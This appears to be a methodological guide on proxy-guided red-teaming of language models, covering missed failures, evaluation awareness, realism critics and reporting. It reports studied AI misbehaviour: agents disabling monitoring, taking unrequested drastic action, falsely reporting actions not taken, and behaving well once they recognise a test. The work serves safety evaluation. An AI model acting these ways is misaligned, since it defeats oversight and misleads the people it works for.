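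The method reduced the number of correct answers or human judgements needed, but not the number of model responses, because it chose which items to evaluate using the tested models' existing responses to every item. To collect fewer final-model responses, a red team would have to choose items using only the proxy's responses. The interval would remain valid, but it would probably narrow more slowly. The method also assumes that each item has one fixed score, as it does when the final model responds at temperature zero. An interval 5 points wide is too wide to give a useful estimate of a behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1% of responses, so well-behaved models would need far more samples.

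## What the search can miss and what its report may claim

The confirmation run on the final model shows which candidates the proxy overrated, but it can't show which ones the proxy underrated, because those are never sent to the final model. In the running example, the search scores 5,000 candidates on the proxy and sends 100 to the final model. Any of the other 4,900 might make the final model fail, and the team wouldn't find out.

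A search guided by a proxy can miss some of the final model's failures. This is acceptable if a team only needs some failures to fix, but it prevents the team from saying how safe the model is. The misses have three main causes: the proxy may lack the skill to misbehave in the relevant way, its developer may have trained it differently, or the final model may recognise a test that the proxy treats as a real situation.

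### Misbehaviour that takes skill

A proxy that lacks the skill for a scenario scores zero on it, just as a well-behaved model would. The team can read the proxy's responses to find where it got stuck, and send those scenarios to the final model regardless of their scores.

More capable models may also misbehave in different ways. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten model variants as AI agents in 16 scenarios about coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, with 25 runs per scenario. In each scenario, proper conduct conflicted with either the agent's own survival or the interests of an organisation it served. The agent had three proper tools and three harmful ones, and one tool of each kind ended the run. A run counted as a failure if the agent ended it with the harmful tool. The failure was *direct* if the agent went straight to that tool and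 *strategic* if it first took another harmful step, such as switching off monitoring.

| Model | All failures | Direct | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 36.7% | 31.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.4% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 60.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.4% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 60.9% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6% | 21.6% | 57.0% |
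| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 93.9% | 68.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.2% | 22.0% | 76.2% |

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B failed about equally often, but the larger model's failures were mostly strategic and the smaller model's were mostly direct. A team looking for concealment would therefore get a weaker signal from the smaller model. Capability doesn't fully explain the difference, because the reasoning models from Qwen and DeepSeek were more direct than their non-reasoning counterparts.

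A proxy can also steer the search toward the wrong subject area. GPT-5.1 failed less often than GPT-5-mini overall but more often in coding (45% against 32%). A team using GPT-5-mini as its proxy would have concentrated on healthcare and finance, where GPT-5-mini failed 46% and 48% of the time and GPT-5.1 failed 15% and 13%. Each figure comes from just four scenarios. Wang and colleagues report rates for whole models rather than for each scenario, so their results don't show how many candidates a proxy would miss.

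### Training that differs between developers

Two equally capable models may fail in different situations because their developers trained them differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in Petri audits of models from three developers. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary audits was often drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It typically did this when it had evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and couldn't reach anyone responsible.

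In longer and subtler audits, GPT-5.5 did this less, while two Claude models misbehaved more. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work, and the number of transcripts scoring high for this rose from 4 to 19. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken, including sending an email when it had no tool to do so, and the number of transcripts scoring high for this rose from 5 to 14.

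If a search for misbehaviour in general used GPT-5.5 as a proxy for Opus 4.8, it would probably favour scenarios with acute pressure. It would drop the long, uneventful workflows in which Opus 4.8 misreports its work, although GPT-5.5 can certainly handle them.

### Noticing the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. If the search uses a proxy that rarely notices tests, it puts little pressure on the proposer to make its scenarios convincing. The final model may then recognise the test and behave well, even if it would fail in the same situation in real use. Testing more candidates on the final model doesn't solve this, because the final score is too low.

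Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how convincing the audits were by showing each model a transcript of its own audit beside a real conversation and asking which looked more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. In one set of ordinary audits, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the audit 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12% and Opus 4.7 3%. A scenario that convinces Haiku may therefore be obviously artificial to Opus.

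Small models may also rely on different clues than large ones to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial details such as invented names. In the two largest models, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if the pattern is right, cleaning up a prompt's format could keep a small proxy from recognizing a test that the final model still recognizes.

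Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness rises steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it increases with size according to a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and found no such rule. Manek used AUROC to measure how well a model's activations separate test prompts from real ones. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered. A team should therefore measure awareness in both the cheaper and the stronger model rather than infer it from their sizes.

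*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Using the final model to criticise the test

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more convincing by using the final model as a critic. Their proposer was Sonnet 4.6. At each turn of an audit:

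1. The proposer writes four versions of its next action, such as a user's message or the output of a simulated tool.
2. A copy of the final model criticises each version and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The proposer revises the version, and another copy of the final model picks the more realistic of the old and new texts. Each version goes through two rounds of criticism and revision.
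4. The four resulting versions compete in a knockout, again with a copy of the final model choosing, and the winner becomes the next action in the audit.

This takes eight critiques and eleven comparisons per turn, in addition to the final model's response. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 30-turn audits from 149 seeds. The table shows how often each model judged its audit more realistic than a real conversation. The costs are estimates that correct for a software inefficiency, which made the real spending higher.

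| Final model | Ordinary audit | With critiques | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 → $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 → $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 → $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 → $23.90 |

The models also voiced suspicion less often, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. Misbehaviour scores rose on the two Claude models and Gemini but fell on GPT-5.5. The rises suggest that ordinary audits miss some failures, but awareness may not be the reason, because the new audits were also longer and less direct. Even the best result, 26%, is far below the 50% that would mean a model couldn't tell the difference.

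In coding scenarios, running the final model inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, also raised the realism rate, from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. Combining the tool with critiques raised GPT-5.5's rate to 9%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer audits, which had 235 turns and could go back and try other branches. The worst branch of each audit showed more misbehaviour than the audits with critiques but looked less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, and realistic ones when a model may be behaving well only because it recognises the test.

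Ahlqvist and colleagues did not try a cheaper critic. The only replacement they report is Opus 4.8 for GPT-5.5, in an experiment with ten seeds. GPT-5.5's critiques had made the audits drift from what the seeds were meant to test, and Opus 4.8 reduced the drift. Opus 4.8's critiques mentioned the seed's specific goal 49% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. To save money, they suggest using critiques only at crucial turns and stopping once an action is realistic enough, but they tested neither idea.

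A much weaker critic would probably do badly, since Haiku 4.5 found its own audits more realistic than real conversations. Another strong model might work as the critic, because when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judged each other's coding audits, both still rated the audits with critiques as more realistic than the ordinary ones.

### Candidates the proposer never writes

Even a perfect proxy can only rank the candidates it receives. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how attack success depends on the proposer across more than 600 pairings of proposer and target model. They first removed the proposers' tendency to refuse. Each proposer then attacked its target directly, with up to 25 attempts per harmful request, so these results concern the proposer and not the proxy.

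Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score s on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They defined the gap between two models as

gap = logit(s of the proposer) − logit(s of the model under attack), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Across most of the models, the typical relationship was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When the proposer and the model under attack both score 62%, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If only the model under attack scores 80% instead, the rate falls to 9%. If only the proposer does, the rate rises to 68%. A proposer that worked well on last year's model may therefore find few weaknesses in this year's, even if the new model has just as many.

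Attack success also depends on factors other than capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, while later Llama models followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that the formula may not apply to proposers specially trained to attack. Transluce's small trained proposer supports this warning, since it could often break GPT-5-main.

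The judge mattered less than the proposer. In tests with two proposers, a better judge improved the choice of the most promising attempt but hardly changed whether any of the 25 attempts worked. A team that keeps all the candidates and responses can repair a weak judge's ranking later, but it can't recover candidates that a weak proposer never wrote.

### Testing a sample of the rejected candidates

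The most direct way to measure misses is to run a random sample of the rejected candidates on the final model. In the running example, the team could draw 200 of the 4,900 rejected candidates and take five responses to each, which would cost $200 at $0.20 per response. The team would count a candidate as a failure if any of its five responses showed the behaviour.

The other rejected candidates may include failures even if a random sample of 200 has none. If a share p of the rejected candidates would fail this test, the chance of drawing 200 without a failure is about (1 − p)^200. This chance is 5% when p is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the 95% upper bound on p, and the search may have missed as many as 73 failing candidates. If the confirmation run found 60 failures on the shortlist, the search could have missed more than half of all failing candidates.

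The bound covers only candidates that would fail at least once in five responses. A candidate that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five, which raises the bound for such candidates to about 108. For candidates that fail 1% of the time, the bound is about 1,500, so the test provides almost no information about rare failures.

For the same $200, the team could take one response to each of 1,000 rejected candidates. If none failed, the upper bound on the number of candidates that fail half the time would be about 29, compared with 75 for five responses to each of 200 candidates. Testing more candidates once is better for measuring misses, and the team can then take more responses to any candidate that fails.

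If the test does find failures, the team can estimate how many the search missed. With four failures among 200 candidates, the estimate for the 4,900 is about 98, with a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 250. The team should then look at what the four failures have in common. If all of them involve long tasks, for example, the team can send the other long tasks to the final model or switch to a more capable proxy.

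The sample has to come from every round of an adaptive search, because early rounds contain types of candidate that the search later stopped producing. Even then, the sample can't include candidates that the proposer would have written if it had learned from the final model's responses. A short search directly on the final model is the best check for these.

### What the results can support

One confirmed failure is enough to show that the final model can fail under the test's conditions, however badly the proxy ranked the other candidates. It doesn't show that the model fails under other conditions. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, telling the agent to maximise overall welfare lowered the failure rate by 23 percentage points when the simulated environment blocked harmful actions, but raised it by 28 points when the environment only gave warnings.

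The success rate on a shortlist doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. If 60 of 100 shortlisted candidates work, the team has found 60 ways to make the model fail, but ordinary users may almost never write anything similar. To estimate how often they would see a failure, the team needs a representative sample of real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one way to use such conversations: researchers at OpenAI remove identifying details from the beginnings of real conversations and let a new model continue them.

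The rate on the shortlist also has to come from the confirmation run's fresh samples. When Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic branch of each long audit of Sonnet 4.6, the selected branches seemed to have a realism rate of 26%, but comparisons not used in the selection gave 18%.

The shortlist is also a poor basis for comparing models. It contains candidates that worked on the proxy, so a model similar to the proxy may look less safe than an equally safe model with different weaknesses. A fair comparison needs either a fixed set of candidates chosen independently of the models or an equally thorough search on each model.

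A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety unless the team has measured what the proxy misses. If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the final model has a certain weakness, and the search would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. The team can roughly estimate this detection rate by adding candidates that human testers have already found to work on the final model and counting how many reach the shortlist. A direct search can also stop too soon. Zhang and Yang's search on GPT-4.1 found serious failures only after its early steps had found none.

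### What to report

A report on a proxy-guided search should state:

- the exact versions of the proxy and the final model, with their system prompts and temperatures
- the proposer and the search method
- the judge, its rubric and how well it agreed with human readers
- the size of the pilot and the agreement it found between the two models
- the number of candidates the search scored, the number it sent to the final model and the number the confirmation run confirmed
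- the number of rejected candidates tested on the final model, and how many failed
- how often the final model said it was in a test
- proxy and final scores side by side, for the same candidates

The choice of judge affects the figure for test awareness as well as the misbehaviour scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several judges with a person's ratings of 65 transcripts. When the judges scored awareness alone, the rank correlation with the person's ratings was 0.82 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.25 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's scores also averaged about two points too low on a ten-point scale, so a report that used it as the judge could easily understate how often the model recognised the test.

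Side-by-side scores might look like this for a cautious final model:

| Candidates | Number | Average proxy score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist, from the confirmation run | 100 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Random sample of rejected candidates | 200 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Here the proxy greatly overstated how often the final model fails, but it was still useful for choosing candidates. If the final scores had been 0.31 and 0.29, the proxy would have been almost useless for that, even though the shortlist would have produced just as many failures.
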